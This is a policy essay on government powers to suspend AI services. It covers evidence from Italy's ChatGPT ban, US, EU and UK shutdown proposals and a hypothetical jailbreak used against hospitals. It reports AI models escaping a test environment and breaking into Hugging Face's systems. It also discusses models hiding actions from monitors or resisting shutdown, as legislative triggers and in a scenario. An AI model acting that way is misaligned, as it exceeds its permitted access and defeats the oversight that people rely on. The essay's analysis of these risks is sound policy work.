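Economists could study the effects of Italy's ChatGPT ban by comparing programmers in Italy with those in neighbouring countries, who kept their access. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, publicly records much of their daily work.

The first study in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared 1,786 programmers in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. One measure of their activity was releases, which are finished versions of software that other people can install. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release on a given day was normally about 2.4%. In Italy it fell by 1.2 percentage points, or half, on the first two working days of the ban. Over the next three working days the difference was too small to detect. This is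 weak evidence of a large loss, because the other three measures showed no significant change, and none of the four changed significantly among programmers who listed no organisation.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that paper with a larger study. It covers more than 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after. On an average day, about 23% of them did some productive work on GitHub. The ban's estimated effect on that share was an increase of 0.6 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the daily chance that an Italian programmer closed an "issue", such as a bug report, fell by about a third.

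Less experienced programmers seemed to do slightly better without ChatGPT. Projects accepted more of their changes, and that result held up after a correction for testing many outcomes at once. Their output also increased, but that result mostly didn't hold up after the correction. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing these programmers down, though they also consider that it may have distracted them.

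Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found a clearer loss. They followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Output in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban. Among the newest quarter of users, it fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered a month after ChatGPT returned, while more experienced users' output did not change significantly.

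The two teams therefore disagree about whether beginners lost or gained. The difference in study length can't be the whole reason, because Bonabi and colleagues got similar results from the first week alone. They counted how much people did, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether people did anything on a given day, a measure that would miss a programmer cutting back from ten changes to five. The longer study is the better guide to the harm a suspension would do, since a few days before Easter are weak evidence about a month.

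### Switching, and getting round the block

The 6.4% figure measures dependence only if it accounts for whatever people switched to. Italians had few good alternatives in 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues checked the launch dates and found that neither had yet reached Europe. GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant, remained available. If many people had switched to it, output should have fallen less on projects in programming languages that Copilot supported. Output fell by 5.2% on those projects and by 8.5% on the others. Bonabi and colleagues treat the two figures as similar, although some switching would produce a gap in this direction.

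Others looked for a way back to ChatGPT. The usual tool is a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52.2 points above the level that Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated from other EU countries. The average gap over the week was 20.6 points. The number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, rose by about 9%. These figures show that people tried to get around the block, but they don't measure how many succeeded.

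Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPNs did not distort their results, because they found the same effects in the first week, when few people would have had one. But searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day, so the first-week results do little to rule out distortion. If many programmers used VPNs to regain access, the true loss from going without ChatGPT was larger than 6.4%.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that some of the programmers in Kreitmeir and Raschky's sample may never have used ChatGPT. The same is true of any study that counts every programmer in a country. If one Italian programmer in five used it, an average fall of 6.4% across all programmers would mean a fall of 32% among users. Nobody knows the real share, so the loss per user could be anywhere from modest to severe.

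People rely on AI much more in 2026 than they did in 2023. Programmers then mostly copied answers out of a chat window, whereas many now have AI write whole changes, and companies run software that calls a model all day. But substitutes have also improved. Someone who lost ChatGPT today could open Claude or Gemini, and the programmers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 got about as much done with an older model. Hua also followed 1,208 programmers through five ordinary upgrades to newer models, and the share of their changes that projects accepted did not rise. The Italian results therefore probably understate the harm from suspending all AI services, and may overstate what programmers would lose if a government suspended one company's service. They provide almost no evidence about how a suspension would affect a hospital whose software works with only one supplier.

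Getting round a block matters more for some dangers than for others. A block meant to protect people's privacy still protects most users if a tenth of them get round it. If the block is meant to stop skilled hackers, they are likely to be among those who get round it. Users also need a version of the service that is still running. ChatGPT was still running outside Italy, so people in Italy could reach it with a VPN, but nobody could reach Fable 5 after Anthropic switched it off for everyone.

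A block that users can evade may also be easier to keep in force, because the keenest users, who would complain most, can keep using the service through VPNs or Tor. But many employers forbid these tools on work devices, as Kreitmeir and Raschky note, so people who use AI at the office may lose access while hobbyists at home keep it.

### Serious incidents without a suspension

Britain, France, India and the EU were also scrutinising Grok in January 2026, but none of them appears in Surfshark's February list of countries that had blocked it. By then xAI had put image generation behind a paywall, which critics said did not fully solve the problem. The EU's later ban on apps that generate sexual deepfakes took effect in early December, according to Euronews' *Ue, entra in vigore il divieto di app che generano deepfake* (2026), almost eleven months after Indonesia blocked Grok. The ban is ordinary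 regulation and came much too slowly to count as an emergency restriction.

The other incidents involved models that broke into real computer systems during tests. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model could hack. It had made them less likely to refuse hacking requests so the test would show their full ability. The models found an unintended way out of the test environment, reached the internet, and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They accessed some internal datasets and login credentials. Hugging Face said it had contained the intrusion and found no tampering with the public models on its site, according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026).

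No government publicly ordered either model suspended afterward. Two members of Congress introduced a bill on emergency shutdowns two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, but the bill generally excludes incidents during structured testing. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also intruded into outside systems during tests in 2026, and no suspensions of those models are publicly known.

| Question | Blocked services | Services left running |
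|---|---|---|
| How many people would lose something after switching? | Many lost access; the best estimate of harm is a 6.4% fall in Italian programmers' output | Very few if officials had stopped only the tests; a great many if they had suspended all of ChatGPT |
| Could they reach a substitute? | Few options in 2023, several by 2025 | Yes for ordinary chat, less easily for business software |
| How visible was the harm? | Hardly visible for privacy, very visible for Grok | Very visible for Grok, technical for the intrusions |
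| Was the supplier domestic? | Never | No for Grok in Europe, yes for the US companies at home |
| Who could give the order? | A regulator or minister, within days | In the United States, officials with disputed powers |
| What ended it, or took its place? | Conditions set by officials, in most cases | xAI's paywall, and containment of the Hugging Face intrusion |

### Whether popularity protected them

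Governments blocked DeepSeek and Grok even though both were popular. Millions of people had downloaded DeepSeek within days of its launch, and by January 2026 Grok was the third most used chatbot app in the world, according to figures that Surfshark cites.

A more plausible version of the theory is that people's dependence on a service protects it, rather than its number of users. These blocks can't refute that version, because no government in this group cut off a service that hospitals or banks could not easily replace. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy acted, DeepSeek was even newer when it was blocked, and Grok's users had other chatbots.

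Grok offers the closest comparison between governments, because several faced the same images in the same month. xAI's paywall can't explain why their decisions differed, since it was already in place when Indonesia and Malaysia acted. Popularity might explain some of the difference. About 30% of people in high-income countries use AI tools, compared with 15% in upper-middle-income and 11% in lower-middle-income countries, so a European government might expect more complaints about a block. But those figures cover all AI tools, and Europeans who lost only Grok would still have had ChatGPT and Gemini.

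Lack of legal power, rather than DeepSeek's popularity, clearly explains why the Garante did not close DeepSeek's website to Italians. It wanted to do so and tried to get internet providers to help, but told a newspaper that it lacked the authority to make them. The explanation is less certain for Britain and the EU, because a government can have the power to block a service and still prefer a slower investigation.

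Popularity is a poor explanation for why officials left ChatGPT running in the Hugging Face case. One of the two models had not been released, so an order to stop testing it would not have affected the public, yet officials gave no such order publicly. It probably mattered more that the intrusion came from a test that OpenAI controlled and that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion. Suspending ChatGPT would have harmed its users without making the test environment safer. In June, by contrast, officials were worried about a technique that worked on a model already open to the public.

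The supplier's nationality may matter too. All six blocks applied to foreign companies, whereas the US government took no public action when American companies' models broke out of their tests. However, nationality is hard to separate from the other explanations because the incidents were so different, and being American did not protect Anthropic from the June order.

### Orders that never became public

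Officials may have discussed suspending other services and decided against it. A minister who drops the idea after hearing how many voters use a chatbot has no reason to announce the decision. The public is therefore unlikely to learn of such cases, though they would be the best evidence that popularity protects a service.

Some missing cases point the other way, because a company can give in before officials issue an order. Google delayed the European launch of Bard, its chatbot at the time, until it had dealt with the Irish data protection regulator's concerns. Surfshark mentions the delay but reasonably does not count it as a ban. If Anthropic had agreed to withdraw Fable 5 when officials telephoned in June 2026, there would have been no order to study, and the public might have heard only that the company had found a problem.

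Nobody knows which kind of hidden case is more common. Internal emails, court filings and testimony from former officials could reveal some of these cases, usually years later. Until then, if officials didn't order a suspension after an incident, it may be because they feared the public's reaction, had already got what they wanted in private, or never considered a suspension.

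## The legal powers to suspend an AI model

Italy's privacy regulator wanted to close DeepSeek's website in 2025 but had no legal power to do so. A government that wanted to suspend a dangerous AI model could face the same problem. The European Union has had the power to suspend such models since August 2026. The United States has two bills, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). In Britain, MPs and peers have proposed a "last-resort" clause, which ministers have rejected.

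| | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (US) | AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Last-resort clause (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force | Bill | Bill | Refused by ministers in September |
| Who decides | European Commission | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | A Secretary of State |
| On what finding | The step is "necessary and appropriate" | Imminent catastrophic risk | A listed kind of incident has already happened | AI has helped compromise important computer systems, and catastrophe may follow |
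| What they can order | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Suspend or restrict any part of its development or use | Any proportionate step, up to shutdown | Shutdown of an AI system or a data centre |
| For how long | No limit | 45 days, then 90, renewable | No limit | No limit |
| Where the company can appeal | EU courts | The department, then a federal court | The department, and a federal appeals court | High Court |
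| What ends it | A decision by the Commission or a court | Expiry, a court, or meeting the order's stated conditions | A decision by the Secretary or a court | An incident report and measures to prevent a repeat |

Neither American bill has become law. If they do not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

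Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a company restrict access to a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A company that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since August 2, 2026, but it does not appear to have publicly used Article 93 to request any of these measures.

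The wording gives the Commission wide discretion to have a model withdrawn. It only has to consider withdrawal "necessary and appropriate", whereas it can request measures to reduce a model's risks only after an evaluation has raised serious concern about large-scale harm in the EU. In practice, the Commission would probably want an evaluation before a withdrawal too, since it would have to defend its decision in court.

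The procedure suits a negotiation better than an emergency. The Commission can start with a "structured dialogue", in which the company offers commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Companies normally get at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, although officials can skip this period when the matter is urgent. Article 93 sets no expiry date for a measure and doesn't require the Commission to state the conditions for lifting it. The Commission can't switch off a model itself, and a fine is hard to collect from a company with no offices or money in Europe.

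### What American officials can do without a new law

No US federal law specifically provides for suspending an AI model, so officials have to use laws written for other purposes. For instance, the export rule behind the June 2026 order applied only to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, but a company that did could obey a similar order and keep serving everyone else in the country.

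Other laws are no better suited to suspending an AI service. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad, but it exempts information and informational materials, which could cover much of what a chatbot produces. The Communications Act lets the president close facilities for wire communication, but only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. The Defense Production Act is mainly for getting companies to make things the government needs, so using it to stop a service would be hard to justify.

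An order based on a law written for other purposes can still work for a while, because a company facing criminal penalties is likely to obey first and sue later. But a court may eventually decide that the law does not cover AI models, and the law may not specify what the company must do to restore its service.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Baeza Garcia (2026) traces it to a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Most of the FRONTIER Act concerns audits and published safety plans, but section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

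In the FRONTIER Act, this means a present or impending danger that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

- It gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
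- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The Secretary could order a full or partial suspension. A partial suspension could apply only to certain users, certain purposes or one means of access, or last only while a particular safeguard was missing. An order could also cover a model that a company had never released and used only internally.

The Secretary can make two kinds of order. A provisional order requires only a preliminary view that the danger exists. The Secretary must normally warn the company first and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding on the current facts.

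Every order must state the conditions for ending it and, if the company could remove the danger, how it could do so. The Secretary must lift the order once the company meets those conditions or the risk has passed, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office. A company can apply for release from the order at any time and must get an answer within 14 days.

The company can also demand a hearing on a provisional order. The Secretary would have to present the evidence behind the order and prove that it was adequate. But the Secretary could also appoint the hearing officer, so the department would be judging its own decision. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

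An order would automatically cover modified versions of the model, including those that customers had adapted for their own work. A hospital that had trained a copy on its own forms would lose that copy too, unless the Secretary made an exception. Older models would stay available unless the order named them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, is the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. It would give the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow an order only after a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

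- A model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

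Only the second kind requires deaths or damage. The fourth is so broad that, read literally, it could include a coding assistant reorganising a customer's database without being asked.

The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate to the incident, and could range from blocking particular accounts to shutting the model down. Companies would have to build the means to do this in advance. When writing the rules, the Secretary would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. The rules would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop.

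A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day, twice the maximum civil penalty in the FRONTIER Act. But the Secretary would not have to state the conditions for lifting an order, and an order with no expiry date could outlast the danger because nobody acted to end it.

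### A test case: attacks on hospitals

Suppose criminals find a jailbreak for Alder 2, the newer model of the hypothetical company Alder. In the first week, they use its agent mode to lock the computers of nine hospitals and demand ransoms. Surgeons postpone operations and ambulances go to other hospitals, but nobody has died. The damage so far is $40 million and growing by $10 million a day. Alder is large enough for both American bills to cover it.

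Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could act on a threat of harm before anyone dies, but the threatened harm must come from a single incident. Nine attacks on nine hospitals might count as nine incidents, each far below the thresholds of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion. The Secretary would have a much stronger case with evidence that the criminals were preparing to attack a single company that stores patient records for 300 hospitals.

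Alder might reply, as Anthropic did in June, that rival models give the same help. This defence would be weaker than it sounds, because the bill excludes risks from information that people can find in similar form elsewhere, but doesn't count another AI model of this kind as "elsewhere". Alder could still argue that a free rival's help is "publicly available", a phrase the bill leaves undefined.

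If the danger seemed too urgent for a warning, a provisional order would take effect as soon as Alder received it. The order could suspend agent mode alone and leave chat and the clinics' dictation running. The deadlines would run from that day.

| Day | Deadline |
|---|---|
| 3 | The Secretary must have sent Congress a copy of the order |
| 10 | Alder must have asked for a hearing, if it wants one |
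| 40 | The Secretary must decide, if Alder asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary makes a new finding |

Alder could speed this up by asking for a hearing immediately. The Secretary would then have to decide by about day 31, and the provisional order would lapse a week later unless a final order replaced it.

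Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would probably have to wait before suspending the model. The obvious trigger is $100 million in damage. The attacks would reach that total on day 13, but someone would have to establish the figure, which can take a long time. The WannaCry attack disrupted Britain's National Health Service in May 2017, and the health department did not publish its estimate of the cost, £92 million, until October 2018.

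The Homeland Security Secretary could act in the first week only by calling the attacks a loss of control. The bill's examples of loss of control include a model that acts against its developer's instructions in a setting related to critical infrastructure. The attacks arguably fit this example, because Alder told its model not to hack and the model hacked hospitals. Alder would answer that the model was doing exactly what a user had asked. The bill mentions operators and users separately but defines neither, so a court could accept either argument.

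The FRONTIER Act therefore has much higher casualty and damage figures than the AI Kill Switch Act but could allow an earlier order. On its most natural reading, the AI Kill Switch Act would leave Alder 2 running until ten people had died or the damage had reached $100 million. It would partly make up for this by requiring companies to be able to cut off accounts or patterns of use that the Secretary identified as risky, even before an incident. The bill does not clearly oblige companies to do so when asked, though with nine hospitals offline, Alder would be under great pressure to agree.

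### What the testing exclusion leaves out

The AI Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave in a controlled environment) or other structured testing. Suppose that, a month before the attacks, Alder's testers had watched Alder 2 break into a mock hospital and hide its actions from their monitors. The Secretary could not have ordered anything in response, even though this would have been the best warning available.

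The exclusion makes sense because if a frightening test result could get a product shut down, companies would have a reason to test less, or to avoid the tests most likely to find a danger.

It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a test affects outside systems, as happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's live systems. The intrusion might be excluded because it happened during a test, or it might count because the environment stopped being controlled once the models reached the internet. Congress could settle this by excluding what a model does inside a test but not the damage it does outside one. The FRONTIER Act has no testing exclusion for emergency orders and covers development and internal use, so the Commerce Secretary could probably stop a dangerous test if the possible harm was large enough.

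### Why British ministers refused a shutdown power

The British proposal began as UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a clause proposed by Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from several parties. The Commons passed the bill on June 16, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, without the clause. In August, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron proposed a similar clause in the House of Lords, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

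The clause would let ministers create the power through regulations. A minister who used it to order a shutdown would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. AI companies and data centres would have to hold regular emergency drills. Before restarting after a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another.

In the Alder case, a British minister could probably act in the first week if the attacks threatened large-scale disruption to hospitals. But the main power only allows the minister to shut down an AI system or a data centre. A minister who wanted to stop agent mode and leave dictation running would have no clear way to order that, and might do nothing because the only available step would hurt too many people.

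*Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that peers said the country needed a "vital safety net". Ministers answered that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere or if developers abroad built a similar one, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

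The argument is strong for a case like Alder's, since a gang attacking a hospital in Leeds could use the model from anywhere. It is much weaker if the danger comes from AI that British hospitals or power companies run themselves. Shutting down those systems in Britain would remove the danger, even if the same model kept running in California.

*An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports a different objection, that British firms would still rely too much on foreign technology. That is true, and it would make the power more painful to use, but it is hardly a reason to go without the power.

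On October 19 ministers proposed an amendment of their own to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Detailed rules would follow consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. The law could cover a developer simply because a British energy company used its model. These powers would help officials find a danger, but would not necessarily let them switch a model off.

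The bill was in its late stages by November 24, when MPs voted on the Lords' changes (Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026) lists how each MP voted). Eight days earlier, a Lords committee had urged ministers to widen the bill's scope and make sure regulators had enough resources to enforce it (Martin, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, 2026). The committee was concerned with cybersecurity in general, but an emergency power over AI would also need regulators with enough resources, because a minister can't act in the first week of an attack if nobody has worked out which model the attackers are using.

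### How the design affects use

None of these powers would oblige anyone to suspend a model, so a minister who feared angry users could leave them unused. The FRONTIER Act is unusual because it could oblige the Secretary to end a suspension. This gives a company a good reason to fix the problem quickly, and may reassure a Secretary who worries about being stuck with an unpopular order. It would do little to persuade a Secretary who didn't want to suspend the model in the first place.

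A high threshold gives a hesitant official a defensible reason to wait, and it can push an eager one to use another law with a lower threshold. To prevent officials from switching laws, the FRONTIER Act makes section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model when an imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason. A Secretary could cite the danger of foreign military use instead, as Lutnick did in June, and the company would have to convince a court that the real reason was something else.

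A restriction with no expiry date continues until somebody takes responsibility for lifting it, and that person will get the blame if an attack follows. Adding an expiry date means the restriction ends by default unless somebody takes responsibility for continuing it.

Renewal can become routine, though. Under the National Emergencies Act, a US national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and later presidents kept renewing it for more than four decades. To renew it, they only had to publish a notice and send it to Congress. Renewing an order under the FRONTIER Act would require a new written finding that the company could challenge in court, which should make the decision less automatic.

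Some evidence on wide discretion comes from national states of emergency, which about nine in ten constitutions provide for. In a 2022 article in *Public Choice*, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared how countries fared after natural disasters. For disasters of similar severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers. Human rights also suffered more where a government could easily declare an emergency. The economists think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

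These findings are correlations, and countries with a history of heavy-handed government may be more likely to write such constitutions. An order against one AI model is also much narrower than a state of emergency, and it would affect a company that can afford good lawyers. They are still a reason to be wary of a test as loose as "necessary and appropriate".

### Objections about rights and access

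The most serious civil-liberties objection to the FRONTIER Act is that judicial review would come too late. Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. A provisional order as short as the June suspension could begin and end without any court considering whether the evidence was good enough.

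Supporters could reply that an emergency power is of little use if a judge can immediately pause an order, and that 45 days is a short time. The bill also requires the Secretary to give Congress the preliminary reasons within three days. But the Secretary would have to publish final orders and not provisional ones, so the public might not learn the reasons for a provisional order. Congress could add a check on provisional orders without letting a judge pause them, by having a court review them quickly while they stayed in force.

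People also use chatbots to write, learn and argue, so a suspension restricts the speech of millions who have done nothing wrong. This is a good argument for graduated measures. An order that blocks one kind of hacking request doesn't affect almost anyone else's speech, and both American bills would allow such an order. The objection applies more strongly to the British clause because its main power is a complete shutdown.

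Smith objects to the British government's October amendment because ministers sought very broad discretion late, when Parliament had little time to examine it. Smith also worries that more regulation will delay access to new models, and cites the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain, and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Slower access would matter to British companies that use the latest models to find flaws in their own systems. However, these delays occurred before any of the emergency powers had been publicly used. Costly routine obligations might well lead a company to hold back a model, but a power that officials expect to use once in several years is less likely to do so.

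A hacker who gained control of a required shutdown mechanism could take a service away from everyone. The British clause would require secure channels for ministers' instructions, which would help but would also give attackers a new target. The safest design may be a simple letter, which was enough in June and didn't require anyone in the government to have access to Anthropic's systems.

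## Whether voters punish governments for taking things away

An official with the legal power to suspend an AI service has to weigh the disruption this would certainly cause, which users would notice within minutes, against the risk of a disaster that may never happen. If a suspension does prevent a disaster, nobody sees what would have happened, so the official may get many complaints and no thanks.

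### How officials weigh the blame

Blame avoidance is the tendency of officials to choose the option they are least likely to be blamed for. Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. A minister who takes $100 from each of 1,000 people and gives $100 to each of 1,000 others should therefore expect to lose support overall.

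Weaver describes several ways politicians protect themselves, and officials could plausibly use them in an AI emergency. They could keep the subject off the agenda by not asking for a test that might produce an alarming result. They could pass the buck by pressing the company to withdraw the model itself. They could also look for a scapegoat, or wait until nearly everyone wanted a suspension before supporting one.

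Blame avoidance doesn't always favour doing nothing, because officials also fear blame for a disaster they could have prevented. An official who cared only about blame would compare two quantities:

expected blame for waiting = chance of disaster × blame for the disaster

expected blame for suspending = blame for the disruption + remaining chance of disaster × blame for the disaster

Suspending is the safer choice for the official when

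chance of disaster > blame for the disruption ÷ (share of the risk that a suspension removes × blame for the disaster)

Suppose a minister learns of a jailbreak for the hypothetical Alder 2 that could let criminals shut down a city's water supply. The minister guesses that a disaster after an ignored warning would lower approval by 40 points, and that a suspension would certainly lower it by 3. Suspending Alder 2 would remove only three quarters of the risk, because some criminals would find other tools. These numbers are invented.

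| Chance of disaster if Alder 2 stays on | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from suspending | Safer choice for the minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 points | 3.5 points | Wait |
| 10% | 4 points | 4 points | Either |
| 20% | 8 points | 5 points | Suspend |

The decision flips at a 10% chance of disaster, but that threshold is very sensitive to the other inputs. If clinics could not work without Alder 2 and the minister lost 12 points by suspending it, the threshold would rise to 40%. If a suspension removed only a quarter of the risk, it would rise to 30%. British ministers made a similar point about risk when they refused a shutdown power. If nobody could show that the minister had received a warning, the minister might lose only 10 points after a disaster, which would also raise the threshold to 40%.

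The public might want the minister to act much sooner. If the disaster would do $10 billion of damage and the suspension would cost $100 million, suspending is worthwhile once the chance of disaster passes about 1.3%. Between 1.3% and 10%, this minister would leave the model on against the public interest. An official who fears blame may also make the opposite mistake, suspending a service on very weak evidence because few people would miss it or its supplier has few allies.

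Officials may have issued the June 2026 order to avoid blame. Few people depended on Fable 5, so officials risked little by removing it, but they would have been heavily criticized if they had left it available and an attack had followed the companies' warnings. Officials who sincerely feared an attack would have made the same choice, so we can't tell from this case which motive mattered more.

A legislature could reduce the temptation to wait by deciding in advance what triggers a suspension. Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, calls this "government by autopilot", in which a formula makes the painful change later and politicians avoid the blame. It has two weaknesses that would matter for AI. Politicians have to agree on the trigger beforehand, and they can override the formula when it suits them, as Swedish and German politicians did in part when they softened automatic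 pension cuts before elections. None of the American, European or British powers and proposals works this way.

Officials may also be wrong to think that shifting blame protects them. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, by Miller and Reeves, reports experiments in which people thought better of leaders who accepted responsibility for a crisis than of those who tried to shift the blame, though leaders did best when there was no crisis. A minister might therefore lose less support by announcing a suspension openly than by getting a company to withdraw its model and denying any part in it.

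### Voters reward relief but not preparation

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) uses American disaster spending to test whether voters reward governments for preventing harm. It combines county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of federal disaster spending and of storm, flood and earthquake damage. It then examines how the vote for the president's party changed when spending in a county changed.

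Disaster relief won votes. When a county's relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. Spending to prepare for disasters, such as on flood defences, had no detectable effect on votes. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of preparation prevented more than $7 of damage within a four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparation.

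Voters may not reward disaster preparation because they can't see a flood that never happened. Healy and Malhotra consider this explanation but could not test it directly, though they did check some others. Voters ignored even the preparation projects that began and ended within one president's term, so confusion about whom to thank is probably not the main reason. Voters were also no more grateful for large projects than for small ones.

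The best clue is that relief spending won votes only when it went directly to individuals, for instance as payments to farmers for lost crops. Relief that helped a whole community, such as money for clearing debris, won none, even though people could see it. This suggests that voters may not reward an official for suspending a dangerous model, even if everyone accepts that the danger was real, because the whole public would share the benefit and no individual would receive anything directly.

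A grant for flood defences gets much less attention than the loss of a famous chatbot would, though, so voters might notice a suspension and credit the government for it. The study also measures whether voters reward governments for spending money, not how they react when a government takes something away, so it is better evidence that prevention wins few votes than that it loses any.

Waiting has electoral risks too. Healy and Malhotra (2010), *Random Events, Economic Losses, and Retrospective Voting*, found that voters punished the president's party for economic damage from tornadoes, which no president can prevent. The earlier county study, which covered all kinds of natural disaster, found no significant penalty for the damage itself. Gasper and Reeves (2011) help explain why the penalty might vary. In elections from 1970 to 2006, they found that voters punished both governors and presidents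 for severe weather damage but reacted far more strongly to how officials responded. For example, presidents lost votes when they turned down a governor's request for aid. An official who did nothing after a warning about an AI model would be in a similarly weak position after an attack.

### What a car ban did to votes in Milan

Milan provides closer evidence because the city stopped people from driving cars they already owned. In July 2018 its centre-left mayor, Giuseppe Sala, announced a weekday ban on the most polluting cars across an area where 97% of residents live. Lega, a right-wing populist party, led the opposition.

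Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Political Consequences of Green Policies*, surveyed 1,073 car owners there, focusing on people with "Euro 4" diesels, an older type that the city added to the ban in October 2019. Owners of the banned diesels reported a median loss of €3,750, about 17% of the median resident's annual pre-tax income.

Drivers of old diesels might vote differently from other people even without a ban. To isolate the ban's effect, Colantone and colleagues first measured how much more often owners of Euro 4 diesels, which the city banned, voted for Lega than owners of Euro 4 petrol cars, which it still allowed. They then subtracted the same diesel-petrol gap among owners of newer Euro 5 cars, all of which the city allowed.

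At the May 2019 European election, the ban made affected owners 13.5 percentage points more likely to vote for Lega, which had the support of 24.4% of the sample. That figure is an average of six versions of the analysis, and it is imprecise. The researchers' benchmark version put the effect at 18.3 points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 34. The survey took place in January 2021, so it also relied on people's memories of how they had voted. But the researchers found no similar shift to Lega at the elections before the ban, which makes it more likely that the ban was the cause.

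Euro 4 diesels could still drive into the area on election day, because their ban began five months later. Their owners were reacting to a loss that the city had announced but not yet fully imposed, although their cars may already have been worth less. Similarly, a government that gave users long notice before suspending an AI service might anger them before the suspension had any safety benefit.

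Affected owners were as likely as other owners to support cutting emissions, and more likely to express interest in donating to a local clean-air group. But they resented paying so much of the cost. They were 36 points more likely than other owners to say that governments and big firms, more than citizens, were responsible for protecting the environment. People can evidently support the purpose of a restriction and still vote in protest at how it treats them.

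Sala's Democratic Party, which introduced the ban, did not lose a detectable number of votes among affected owners. About half of the people who switched to Lega, the ban's loudest opponent, had previously voted for small parties, and only 3% came from the Democratic Party. The votes Lega gained from the ban could still matter to an official, because a stronger opponent may repeal the policy.

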